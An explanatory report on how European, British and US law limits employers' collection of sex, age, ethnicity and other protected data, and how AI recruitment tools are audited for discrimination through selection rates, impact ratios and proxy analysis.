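# Legal limits on collecting protected attributes in AI hiring, and how recruitment tools are audited for discrimination under them

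## Why testing a hiring tool for discrimination takes group data

Automated recruitment tools help employers and recruitment agencies advertise vacancies, search for candidates, read CVs, score tests and interviews, and rank applicants. Discrimination law covers the decisions employers make with these tools, just as it covers a recruiter's own choices. An audit for discrimination compares how different groups of applicants fare, for example whether the tool advances women as often as men, or older applicants as often as younger ones. The auditor therefore has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many employers hold no record of this, and in much of Europe the law limits what they may ask or keep.

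### Where automated tools act in recruitment

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, reports that the average job posting yields more than 100 candidates, which partly explains why employers want help sorting them. The survey divides algorithmic hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation.

Sourcing builds the pool of candidates. Software helps write job advertisements, and advertising platforms' algorithms determine which users see them. Search and recommendation systems suggest candidates to recruiters and vacancies to job seekers. Discrimination at this stage is hard to audit because it can happen before anyone applies. A woman who was never shown an advertisement does not appear in the applicant records, so a comparison of applicants will miss her.

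Screening cuts the applicant pool to a number that people can interview. A CV parser extracts skills, job titles and dates, and a scoring model compares them with the job description. Questionnaires may filter out anyone without a driving licence or give priority to applicants with more years of experience. Some employers ask applicants to play games that measure soft skills, or to record video answers, which a model scores from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Chatbots ask applicants basic questions and schedule interviews.

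At the selection stage, people do most of the interviewing, while software runs background checks or estimates how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Evaluation comes after hiring, but it can affect later hiring because developers often train the next screening model on performance ratings and length of service. If women left a firm early because colleagues harassed them, a model that predicts length of service from the firm's records may give lower scores to women who apply later.

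The stages overlap, and the same CV-reading program can be used for sourcing in one firm and for screening in another. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) describe a shift from systems that score one CV against one job, or sort a list, to workflows in which software retrieves evidence about candidates, compares them and prepares or carries out the next step. They use the term "recruiting agent" only for a system that uses tools, keeps track of a case and adapts its next step as it goes. Keyword search, fixed filters and human review are still used alongside the newer parts.

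Zhao and Wei object to calling every score an "AI match score", since one may estimate whether a person meets the stated requirements and another whether that person is likely to reply to a message. An auditor similarly has to choose which decision to examine. "Passing" could mean reaching the first page of a ranked list, scoring above a threshold or being invited to interview. Men and women may do equally well at one of these points and very differently at the next.

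### What the law forbids and what an audit compares

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity, religion, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list differs by country.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. A scoring rule that deducts points from every applicant over 50 would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American terms, arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A minimum height for all applicants, for example, excludes more women than men, so the employer has to show why the job requires it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law in the United States, also uses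 the term "adverse impact". In guidance on hiring algorithms that it has since removed from its website, the EEOC (2025) applied both terms to selection procedures that have a disproportionately large negative effect on a legally protected group.

An auditor can sometimes find direct discrimination by inspecting a tool's inputs and rules. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot that way, since the rule looks harmless and the disadvantage usually emerges only when someone counts results over many applicants. Two simple quantities do most of the counting. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes on to the next stage. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

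impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The most successful group has a ratio of 1 by definition, and every other group has a ratio of 1 or less. If the pool includes several ethnic groups, each gets its own ratio, measured against the most successful group.

The usual threshold for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. Under the guidelines that contain the rule (EEOC, 2024), a lower ratio may mean little if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If a tool passes 7 of 20 women (35%) and 9 of 20 men (45%), the ratio is 0.78, but one more woman passing would have raised it to 0.89. In such cases, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A group can also be at a real disadvantage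 when the ratio is above 0.8. If a tool passes 41% of 10,000 women and 46% of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.89, but chance could not plausibly explain a five-point difference among so many people. The EEOC accepts that these smaller differences may count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant.

The rule is well known, but its legal standing is less secure. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. The EEOC now wants to rescind them. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised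 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rescission had appeared by early December 2026.

Auditors will keep calculating impact ratios whatever happens to the federal guidelines. New York City, for example, requires employers to obtain a bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. Under the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the audit must calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. The auditor must then compare these rates to determine an impact ratio, according to the legal blog Byte Back.

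### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

An employer that keeps sex out of a hiring tool still needs to test it, because the tool can disadvantage women through other information in an application that correlates with sex. A proxy is a recorded feature, such as a name, postcode or career gap, that is statistically linked to a protected attribute. Career gaps are a proxy for sex because women do more of the caring for children and relatives, and so spend more time out of paid work. Fabris and colleagues add that the languages on a CV may indicate a migration background, and that the pitch and colour of a voice in a video interview may indicate gender.

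A hypothetical tool screens CVs without access to applicants' sex. It passes 50% of applicants without a career gap and 10% of those with one. Among the applicants, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, the results are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 400 | 100 |
| of whom pass (10%) | 40 | 10 |
| Applicants without a gap | 600 | 900 |
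| of whom pass (50%) | 300 | 450 |
| Total who pass | 340 | 460 |
| Selection rate | 34% | 46% |

The impact ratio for women is 0.34 ÷ 0.46, or 0.74, which is below four-fifths. Yet a woman with a gap has the same chance as a man with a gap, and the same is true of women and men without one. The whole difference arises because a larger share of women than men have a gap, and the tool rejects most applicants who do. Changing the name on a CV from Anna to Thomas would not change the result, because the program ignores names.

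Deleting the career gap as well might help, but the tool could still infer it from many other details in the CV. The dates of each job reveal the gap, and a low total of years worked suggests it if the candidate graduated long ago. A developer could remove every feature correlated with sex, but the tool would then lose much of the information an employer has good reason to consider, including experience.

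The ratio of 0.74 shows a disparity that the employer needs to justify, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. The employer may be able to justify giving weight to a long absence if the job depends on recent practice. The ratio also gives the employer a reason to ask whether a milder rule would work as well.

If the applicants' sex is missing from the records, as it is in many employers' files, the employer can still see that 500 people had a gap and 50 of them passed, that 1,500 had none and 750 of them passed, and that the overall pass rate was 40%. These totals fit very different situations, even if the employer knows that half the applicants were women. If women and men had gaps equally often, 250 people in each group would have one, both groups would pass at 40%, and the impact ratio would be 1. If all 500 people with a gap were women, 30% of women and 50% of men would pass,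 for a ratio of 0.60. If all 500 were men, the totals would be the same, but men would have the lower pass rate. Nobody can work out which of these happened without knowing the applicants' sex, or at least how it relates to career gaps in this pool. Knowing that women generally take more career breaks makes some of these possibilities more likely, but it does not give the impact ratio for one employer's applicants.

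Other measures of fairness also require the auditor to split applicants by group. Fabris and colleagues describe several besides the impact ratio. One is the difference between selection rates, which is 12 percentage points in the example. Another compares true-positive rates, meaning the share of suitable applicants in each group whom the tool passes. Many people find this closer to what fairness in hiring ought to mean, since it does not require equal results from groups that differ in suitability. But it needs more data, because the auditor has to know which applicants were suitable, including those whom the employer rejected and never saw at work.

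### The legal conflict and the scattered data

Discrimination law holds employers responsible for the unequal results of a neutral-looking tool, and some rules, such as New York City's, explicitly require a comparison of groups. But other laws restrict the data needed for that comparison. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strictly limits the recording of ethnicity, religion, health and similar data, and labour law in many countries limits what a recruiter may ask. These restrictions protect many of the same applicants, since a recruiter who does not know someone's religion will find it harder to discriminate on that ground. They also mean that an employer may have to answer for a disadvantage it lacks the data to measure. The EU's AI Act makes this problem more pressing by adding duties to examine hiring tools for bias.

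Even where the law allows an audit, the vendor and the employer tend to each hold only part of the information needed. The vendor usually knows which features the model uses, what data it was trained on and what scores it produces. The employer knows who got an interview and who got the job, and it often sets the score threshold. The impact ratio depends on that threshold, so a vendor that tests its product at one threshold cannot assume the same ratio for a client that interviews only the top 5%. An employer that buys access to scores may have no way of finding out that a career gap lowered them.

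Often neither company holds the protected attributes. A first name on an application frequently suggests sex, and a graduation year suggests age, but a CV seldom reveals disability or religion reliably enough to count applicants by group. An employer's personnel files may well record the sex and date of birth of the people it hires, if only for payroll. To calculate a selection rate, the employer also needs those details for everyone it rejected, which for most vacancies is nearly every applicant.

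## Laws that stop employers asking or recording

An employer could collect the missing details by adding questions to its application form. In the European Union, each question must comply with both the GDPR, which applies in every member state, and national labour law, which is stricter in several countries.

### What the GDPR requires for any attribute

The GDPR regulates everything an employer does with personal data, from asking applicants for it to deleting it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so a spreadsheet that records each applicant's sex next to a number instead of a name still contains personal data if somebody can match the numbers to names.

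The employer first needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests must weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a city council may need a different basis from a private firm for the same audit.

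Article 5 also sets a rule of purpose limitation, under which an organisation may collect data only for stated, legitimate purposes and may not later use them in ways that conflict with those purposes. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, gives the example of a developer that gathers sensitive data to correct a recruitment tool and then breaks the rule by using them for advertising. The same rule should keep answers given for an audit away from the recruiter choosing among the applicants.

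The GDPR also limits how employers reuse data they already have. If a firm recorded dates of birth for payroll, it has to show that using them in an audit is compatible with that original purpose. The GDPR generally treats statistical work as compatible if the organisation protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.

Data minimisation limits collection to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation limits how long the employer can keep data that identify people. To compare women and men, an auditor needs each applicant's sex and result, but not a photograph or home address. To compare age groups, it can usually use age bands instead of dates of birth. Once the auditor has counted how many people in each group passed, it can keep the counts and delete the individual records.

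### Sex, age and the Mousse judgment

As Ruohonen points out, sex and age are not special category data, even though discrimination law protects both. An employer can therefore record them without an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. It still needs a legal basis and a purpose, and courts may examine both closely, as they did in a case about train tickets.

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then took the case to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which referred the dispute over EU law to the European Court of Justice. That court ruled on 9 January 2025.

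SNCF Connect wanted the titles so that it could address customers in the customary way. According to *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, this was not objectively indispensable to a contract for a train journey, and the company could have used a neutral greeting for everyone. The company also argued that it needed to know some passengers' gender, for example on night trains with compartments reserved for women. The Court did not accept that as a reason to ask every customer, including those travelling by day.

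The company could not easily rely on legitimate interests either. Under the ruling, reproduced on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, this basis fails if any one of three conditions is met: the company did not tell customers what its interest was when it collected the data, it processed more data than the interest strictly required, or the customers' rights outweighed the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The Council of State later ruled against the compulsory titles.

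A compulsory "Mr or Ms" field on a job application is open to the same objection if the employer uses it only for greetings in emails. Auditing is a different purpose, and the Court did not decide in Mousse whether it would justify the question. The Court's test is whether the organisation could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that restricts people's rights less. An employer that wants separate selection rates for women and men has a good argument for asking, because it cannot calculate them from overall totals. It would find it harder to justify showing each reply to the recruiter or requiring applicants to answer.

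Ruohonen suggests that a legal obligation may serve as the basis for correcting age and gender bias. This basis is less secure than it seems, because discrimination law generally prohibits employers from disadvantaging women or older applicants but does not require them to record anyone's sex or age. Under Article 6, the law that creates the obligation should also determine the purpose of the processing. Legitimate interests look safer for a private employer, provided it explains the audit to applicants when it asks for this information.

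### Special category data and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans, by default, the processing of data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Information about a disability will usually count as health data. The word "revealing" extends the ban beyond direct statements, and *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that it can cover an ethnicity inferred from a surname or address.

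An employer that wants to record special category data needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR, as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Several of the exceptions clearly do not apply to an audit. For example, one covers data that people have manifestly made public, but an applicant who mentions a church group in a CV has told only the employer.

The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest and statistics look more promising, but each depends on further law that authorises the processing and provides safeguards. The employment law exception can also rest on a collective agreement. The United Kingdom has legislated for equality monitoring, and Article 4a of the EU AI Act now permits some uses of sensitive data to counter bias. An employer in a country without a suitable law cannot create the exception by declaring that its audit serves the public.

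*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) found only one possible exception under the GDPR alone that would let a company monitor a hiring tool already in use: the applicant's explicit consent.

### Why consent to an employer rarely counts

Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, which requires a real chance to refuse. Job applicants seldom have one, because the employer decides whether to hire them and they may fear that a blank answer will make them look difficult or secretive. A recruiter's promise to ignore the answers does little to help, since applicants cannot check whether the recruiter keeps it.

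The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities and issues guidance on the GDPR, considers consent unlikely to be freely given when one side has much more power than the other. He et al. conclude that a hiring company generally cannot rely on consent to process sensitive data for fairness monitoring. Ruohonen goes further and treats consent in recruitment as invalid.

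The Board's guidance is slightly less absolute. The Board accepts that employees can consent in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and staff who would rather not appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. An application form cannot easily offer a similar alternative. Adding a "prefer not to say" option helps, but the employer still receives the answers while deciding whom to interview.

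He and colleagues propose that an independent organisation should request the data after candidates have received their results, and that the employer should take no part in collecting them. Applicants would then have less to fear from refusing, which would weaken the objection that their consent is not freely given. Under some national laws, though, even freely given consent does not make collection lawful.

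### Denmark and Finland

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employment. Denmark's ban, in its Discrimination Act of 1996, is older than the GDPR. Section 4 forbids an employer to request, obtain, or receive and use information about an employee's race, colour, religion or belief, political opinion, sexual orientation, or national, social or ethnic origin. The text consolidated in April 2024, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om forbud mod forskelsbehandling på arbejdsmarkedet m.v*, also lists gender identity, gender expression and sex characteristics. A person whose rights the employer violates can claim compensation.

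The Danish employment ministry (Beskæftigelsesministeriet) explains in its non-binding *Vejledning om Forskelsbehandlingsloven* (2024) that the ban applies before and during employment, however the employer learned the information. If someone mentions their Jewish family in conversation, for example, the employer may not use that information. A country report on Danish law excerpted in vLex's *Positive action (Article 5 Directive 2000/43, Article 7 Directive 2000/78)* states that neither anonymity nor informed consent lifts the ban. It describes section 4 as a barrier for private employers that want to actively offer equal opportunities.

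Section 9 makes an exception to the ban where special legislation provides otherwise. An employer that wants to audit its hiring by ethnicity therefore needs a statute that permits it. It is less clear whether the ban covers an independent auditor. Section 4 addresses employers, and an answer to a parliamentary question published by the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, describes the Act as concerning only the relationship between employers and their employees or applicants. An outside organisation that collected ethnicity data for its own research might therefore fall outside section 4. If the employer commissioned the work and used the results, however, it could appear to be obtaining through someone else information that it may not obtain itself.

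Section 4's list does not include sex, age or disability. A separate equal treatment law covers sex discrimination, and another Danish law limits questions about health to illnesses that matter substantially for the job. Since July 2022, section 5(2) has forbidden employers to request an applicant's age when the applicant submits, uploads or types in an application. Before then, according to an earlier answer from the Folketinget, employers could ask an applicant's age but could not use it to select people.

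According to the ministry's guidance, the rule is meant to stop employers from sorting applicants electronically by age before anyone has considered their qualifications, so employers have to remove the age and date-of-birth fields from their recruitment systems. An employer that breaks the rule risks a fine. Without those fields, employers can no longer use data from these systems to check whether a scoring model rejects older applicants for some other reason, such as the date of their last qualification.

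Danish employers can still check whether someone may legally work in the country. *Gode råd om at undgå diskrimination*, advice from the business association Dansk Erhverv, says they may ask for citizenship or a copy of a passport to do so. Citizenship is a poor measure of ethnic origin, since many people from ethnic minorities are Danish citizens. A passport also gives a date of birth, but the check is meant to confirm identity and citizenship.

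Finland reaches a similar result without listing protected attributes. Section 3 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life* (2004) allows an employer to process only personal data that are directly necessary for the employment relationship. The data must also relate to the parties' rights and obligations, to benefits the employer provides, or to the special nature of the work. These limits apply even if the employee consents to further processing. Section 2 extends the rules to job applicants "as appropriate". Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki yksityisyyden suojasta työelämässä annetun lain 4 ja 21 §:n muuttamisesta* (2025) amended only sections 4 and 21 of the Act.

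The necessity rule may make it harder for employers to comply with Finland's own equality law. The Non-discrimination Act requires employers of every size to promote equality, including in how they choose employees. *Do we need data to promote diversity and equality*, by the law firm Castrén & Snellman, notes that an employer that wants to improve a group's position needs to know how many people belong to it, but data protection law may prevent the employer from collecting that information. The employer might argue that promoting equality is one of its obligations under section 3. That argument is harder to make for rejected applicants, because they never have an employment relationship for which the data could be necessary.

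The law firm Roschier says in *LGBTQI+ in the workplace* (2023) that Finnish law generally prohibits asking about ethnic background or sexual orientation, among other things. An employer can avoid this problem with an anonymous survey if nobody can trace the answers to individuals, because the answers are then no longer personal data. But an auditor cannot use those answers to calculate selection rates without linking them to the tool's decisions about each person. Such a survey could show that 8% of applicants have a disability, but not how many of them the tool rejected.

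The Finnish Act also requires a person's consent for personality and aptitude tests, and the employer must ensure that the method is reliable and the findings are free from error. An employer could meet that duty with evidence of accuracy, without showing how the test affects different ethnic groups.

*The law regulating data protection in working life is broken*, by the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, argues that the necessity rule in section 3 is stricter than the GDPR allows national employment rules to be. A court could agree, but an employer that collected applicants' ethnicity on that basis would take a considerable risk. Even without section 3, the employer would still face Article 9 of the GDPR and the problem of consent.

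### Italy and France

Italian law has one ban for employers and another for employment agencies. Article 8 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 forbids employers, both when hiring and during employment, to inquire into a worker's political, religious or trade union opinions, or into facts irrelevant to the worker's professional aptitude. The article also covers inquiries made through third parties, such as consultants.

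Article 10 of Legislative Decree 276 of 2003 forbids the agencies to investigate people, process their data or preselect them on the basis of characteristics including sex, age, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation, disability and health. The ban expressly applies even if the worker consents. There is an exception for a characteristic that affects how someone does the job or is an essential requirement for it, such as a dancer's sex for a particular role. The decree separately allows services that help disadvantaged people into work, but it has no general exception for auditing a selection tool.

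These rules treat employers and agencies differently, even if they use the same software. An Italian employer may have an argument under the GDPR for recording applicants' sex, although it would still have to satisfy the Workers' Statute's relevance test. An agency screening the same applicants faces an express restriction on sex and age.

In France, Article L1221-6 of the Labour Code allows an employer to ask applicants for information only to assess their ability to do the job or their professional skills, and the information must have a direct and necessary link to one of these. A bank may ask about an applicant's experience with credit analysis but not about their religion. Read literally, the article also rules out asking about ethnicity solely for an audit, because the answer would not help the employer assess the applicant.

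French constitutional law also restricts ethnic statistics, though it does not ban all data about origin. In November 2007 the Constitutional Council reviewed a bill to make studies of diversity and discrimination easier, and held that such studies could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers can therefore record where people and their parents were born, or their nationalities, without assigning anyone to an official ethnic group.

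The CNIL's guidance similarly allows voluntary workplace diversity surveys under certain conditions, preferably with anonymous answers. Employers may ask about birthplace, nationality or experiences of discrimination, but may not sort staff using a standard list of racial or ethnic categories. Such a survey can show that employees whose parents were born abroad report more discrimination. But data on parents' birthplaces are of little use for detecting discrimination against the French-born grandchildren of immigrants, who may face it because of their names or appearance.

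### The reasons for the restrictions

Governments have used records of people's religion or ethnicity to persecute them. Dutch authorities recorded religion in population registers for ordinary administration, and the German occupiers used these registers to find Jews during the Second World War. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed. In occupied Paris, the police built a card index of Jewish residents from a compulsory census in 1940, then used it for arrests and deportations. People who answered truthfully could not control how later officials used their answers.

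An employer's file of applicants is much smaller than a national register, but recruitment platforms can be very large. The European platform in He and colleagues' project has more than 10 million candidates. A company that recorded religion or sexual orientation on that scale would hold a list that hackers or a future government might want. This is a strong reason to avoid central, identifiable records and to delete answers quickly, but a weaker reason to avoid keeping only the counts that an audit produces.

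Privacy matters even if an employer never misuses the information, because an applicant may not want the employer to know about an illness or a same-sex partner. The Finnish Act is meant to protect privacy at work. Bird & Bird's *Balancing the diversity* explains that the Danish legislature considered traits such as sexual orientation and ethnic origin irrelevant to an employer. That view is plausible when a recruiter is judging one candidate, but it overlooks the employer's need to know whether its procedure disadvantages people with those traits.

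The bans also aim to prevent direct discrimination by keeping recruiters ignorant of protected attributes. A 2006 French law extended this idea by requiring firms with at least 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the decree needed to put it into effect, and parliament made the practice optional in 2015.

The French public employment service tested anonymous CVs in eight départements in 2009 and 2010. It invited firms with vacancies to take part, and randomly assigned those that agreed to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without details such as name, address, sex and age. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon evaluated the experiment in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). They grouped together immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods, and compared this group's invitations to interview with everyone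 else's.

| | Ordinary CVs | Anonymous CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, their children and residents of deprived areas | about 1 in 10 interviewed | about 1 in 22 interviewed |
| Other applicants | about 1 in 8 interviewed | about 1 in 6 interviewed |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Hiding the names made the gap much wider. The researchers attribute this to recruiters having made allowances for applicants with a minority name or an address in a poor area. Recruiters may have judged time out of work or an imperfectly written CV less harshly if they thought the applicant had faced more obstacles, and they could not do so once the name and address were hidden.

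The finding that anonymity harmed minority applicants may not apply to all employers, because firms chose whether to join, and those that did seem to have treated minority applicants relatively well beforehand. Employers determined to reject applicants with North African names had reason to stay out, and anonymity might have helped their applicants. The evaluation also found that recruiters tended to favour candidates of their own sex, and that anonymous CVs removed this tendency. In Gothenburg, Sweden, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that anonymous applications raised the chances of an interview for both women and applicants of non-Western origin, but only the women also received more job offers.

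Withholding a protected attribute from recruiters can therefore prevent some direct discrimination, but the effect depends on how they were using it. It does not protect against a neutral rule that penalises career gaps, whether a person or a program applies the rule. Nor does it justify withholding the attribute from an auditor who has no say in hiring. The Danish ban, however, covers the whole employer, including colleagues who might check the recruiters' work.

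The table shows what an employer may ask an applicant in each legal system. Where national law allows a question, the GDPR's conditions still apply.

| System and attribute | May an employer ask? | On what condition? | For what use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: sex, age | Yes | Legal basis under Article 6, and notice to applicants | A stated purpose that requires the data, which can be an audit |
| GDPR: ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, health | Generally no | An Article 9 exception; consent to the employer is rarely valid | Only the use the exception covers |
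| Denmark: ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity | No | Special legislation must provide otherwise | The use that legislation allows |
| Denmark: age | Not in the application process | The Act must allow the employer to prefer a particular age group | Applying that preference |
| Denmark: sex | Section 4 does not forbid it | GDPR conditions | As under the GDPR |
| Denmark: health | Within limits | The illness must matter substantially for the job | Assessing fitness for the work |
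| Finland: any attribute | Rarely | Direct necessity for the employment relationship; consent is no substitute | Rights, obligations or benefits at work, or the special nature of the job |
| Italy, employers: religion | Generally no | Consent does not lift the ban | None in ordinary hiring |
| Italy, employers: other attributes | Within limits | Relevance to professional aptitude | Assessing the applicant |
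| Italy, agencies: sex, age, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, disability | Generally no, even with consent | The attribute must affect how the person does the job or be essential to it | Selecting for that requirement |
| France: any attribute | Within limits | A direct and necessary link to the job or to professional skills | Assessing the applicant |
| France: origin, in a separate diversity survey | Yes, through birthplace or nationality | Voluntary answers, preferably anonymous, and no ethnic or racial categories | Studying diversity and discrimination |

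## Where monitoring of applicants is allowed or required

Article 9 of the GDPR lets national law authorise the use of special category data for reasons of substantial public interest. The United Kingdom passed such a law for equality monitoring in 2018, while it was still in the EU. Northern Ireland requires employers to monitor whether applicants come from the Protestant or the Catholic community. Since 1978, federal guidelines in the United States have directed employers to keep records of applicants' race and sex, though the current administration wants to withdraw the guidelines.

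### Great Britain's monitoring condition

Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 contains the exception that employers in Denmark and France lack. An organisation may process data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical belief, health, and sexual orientation if it needs the data to check whether different groups have equal opportunities or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality. The exception does not cover political opinions or trade union membership, so an employer cannot use it to check whether a tool rejects union members.

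An employer that relies on paragraph 8 does not need the applicant's consent, so the imbalance of power between them is no longer an obstacle. The employer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It also needs a written policy explaining how it protects the data and when it deletes them.

The Act sets three further limits. The employer may not use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, so it may count how many Black applicants passed a CV filter but may not look up one applicant's ethnicity before deciding whether to interview her. It also may not process the data in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. If an applicant objects in writing, the employer must stop using that applicant's data within a reasonable time.

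This wording easily covers comparing a tool's selection rates. It is less clear whether a vendor could use the same answers to retrain its model. The vendor could say the retraining promotes equality, but the retrained model would then make decisions about individuals, and paragraph 8 does not define how direct the link to those decisions has to be.

British discrimination law also allows monitoring. Section 60 of the Equality Act 2010 generally stops employers from asking about health or disability before they offer someone a job, but it makes an exception for questions needed to monitor the diversity of applicants. Monitoring is optional for private employers, but some public bodies must do it. Scottish regulations of 2012, for example, require listed authorities to gather information each year on the protected attributes of the people they recruit.

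Monitoring is not routine, even where the law allows it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spent most of 2025 asking employers how they automate recruitment. Its *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) concluded that employers should adopt good practice in monitoring for fairness and bias, and extend it where it already exists.

The ICO's *Introduction* to the findings explains that the ICO contacted 37 employers. It picked them by searching the web and reading vendors' case studies, then checked their privacy notices for signs of automated decisions. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with the other 21. Most employers thought they were unlikely to be making decisions without meaningful human involvement, but the ICO judged that 16 probably were. All 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report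 on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) links this misjudgement to the lack of monitoring, because employers that do not recognise an automated decision do not put the required safeguards around it.

These figures cannot show how common the problem is among British employers, because the ICO looked for firms that used automated tools. It read documents, asked questions and watched some demonstrations, but did not calculate selection rates. It could therefore find that monitoring is patchy, but not establish whether any tool disadvantaged a protected group.

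The rules on automated decisions also changed during the inquiry. Since 5 February 2026, British employers have been able to make fully automated decisions on almost any legal basis, including legitimate interests, if they offer safeguards such as a right to contest the result. A decision that uses special category data must meet an additional condition, which gives employers another reason to keep monitoring answers out of the tool's inputs. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions alongside its findings, and the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* (2026). The ICO does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

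### Northern Ireland's residuary method

The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* found tools that inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone. Legislation in Northern Ireland provides for employers to make a similar inference about religion.

Northern Ireland's monitoring duty dates from 1989, when Catholic men there were more than twice as likely as Protestant men to be unemployed. The duty is now set out in the Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998. Private employers with more than ten full-time employees must register with the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland and send it an annual return with the number of employees and applicants by sex and community background. At least once every three years, they must also review whether Protestants and Catholics have fair participation in their workforce, and consider affirmative action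 if either group does not.

The principal method of monitoring is to ask applicants, on a standard form, whether they are members of the Protestant community, the Roman Catholic community or neither. This records "community background", which is not quite the same as belief, so an atheist from a Catholic family can truthfully tick the Roman Catholic box. Applicants may leave the question blank, but anyone who knowingly gives a false answer commits an offence.

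If the applicant does not answer, the employer can use the residuary method, set out in monitoring regulations of 1999. The employer looks for evidence of community background in the information the applicant has already supplied, such as schools attended, names, address, sports, or membership of clubs and societies. For example, if an applicant's form mentions a Catholic grammar school and a Gaelic football club, the employer would record her as Catholic. If the form contains no useful evidence, the employer records her background as not determined. The Equality Commission warns applicants in its model questionnaire that employers are encouraged to use this method.

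The method gives far more complete figures than a voluntary question alone, and it limits the distortion that arises when one community is more reluctant to answer than the other. But the employer classifies people who chose not to disclose their background, and it will classify some of them wrongly. The inference works as well as it does because Northern Ireland's schools remain largely separate, with fewer than one pupil in ten at a formally integrated school. It is much less informative about someone who grew up in Lagos or Vilnius. The same evidence would do little to identify disability or sexual orientation, neither of which the duty covers.

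If the annual return shows that Catholics make up 45% of applicants but only 30% of those appointed, the employer cannot tell from the return alone whether a CV-screening program, an aptitude test or the interview panel caused the difference. To find out, the employer has to keep each applicant's result at every stage and compare the results with the monitoring data.

### Applicant records and EEO-1 reports in the United States

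American employers keep two kinds of group data, only one of which concerns applicants. Both originate in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and it requires employers to keep whatever records the EEOC prescribes as relevant to determining whether they have discriminated.

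Employers keep applicant records under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that also contains the four-fifths rule. The records should show how selection procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. Employers with more than 100 employees should check for adverse impact at least once a year, for each job and for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force. If the whole hiring process shows adverse impact, they should separately examine its components, which today could include a scoring model. If an employer keeps no data and a group is underrepresented in the job, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

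The other source is the EEO-1 report, an annual count of employees by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to file it since 1966.

Selection rates cannot be calculated from an EEO-1 report because it leaves out rejected applicants. Suppose a firm hires 10 women and 40 men in a year. If 200 women and 800 men applied, both groups had a selection rate of 5%. If 500 women and 500 men applied, the rates were 2% and 8%, and the impact ratio for women was 0.25. The firm's EEO-1 report would be the same in both cases. The EEOC can still use the report to compare the firm's workforce with those of similar employers and decide where to look more closely.

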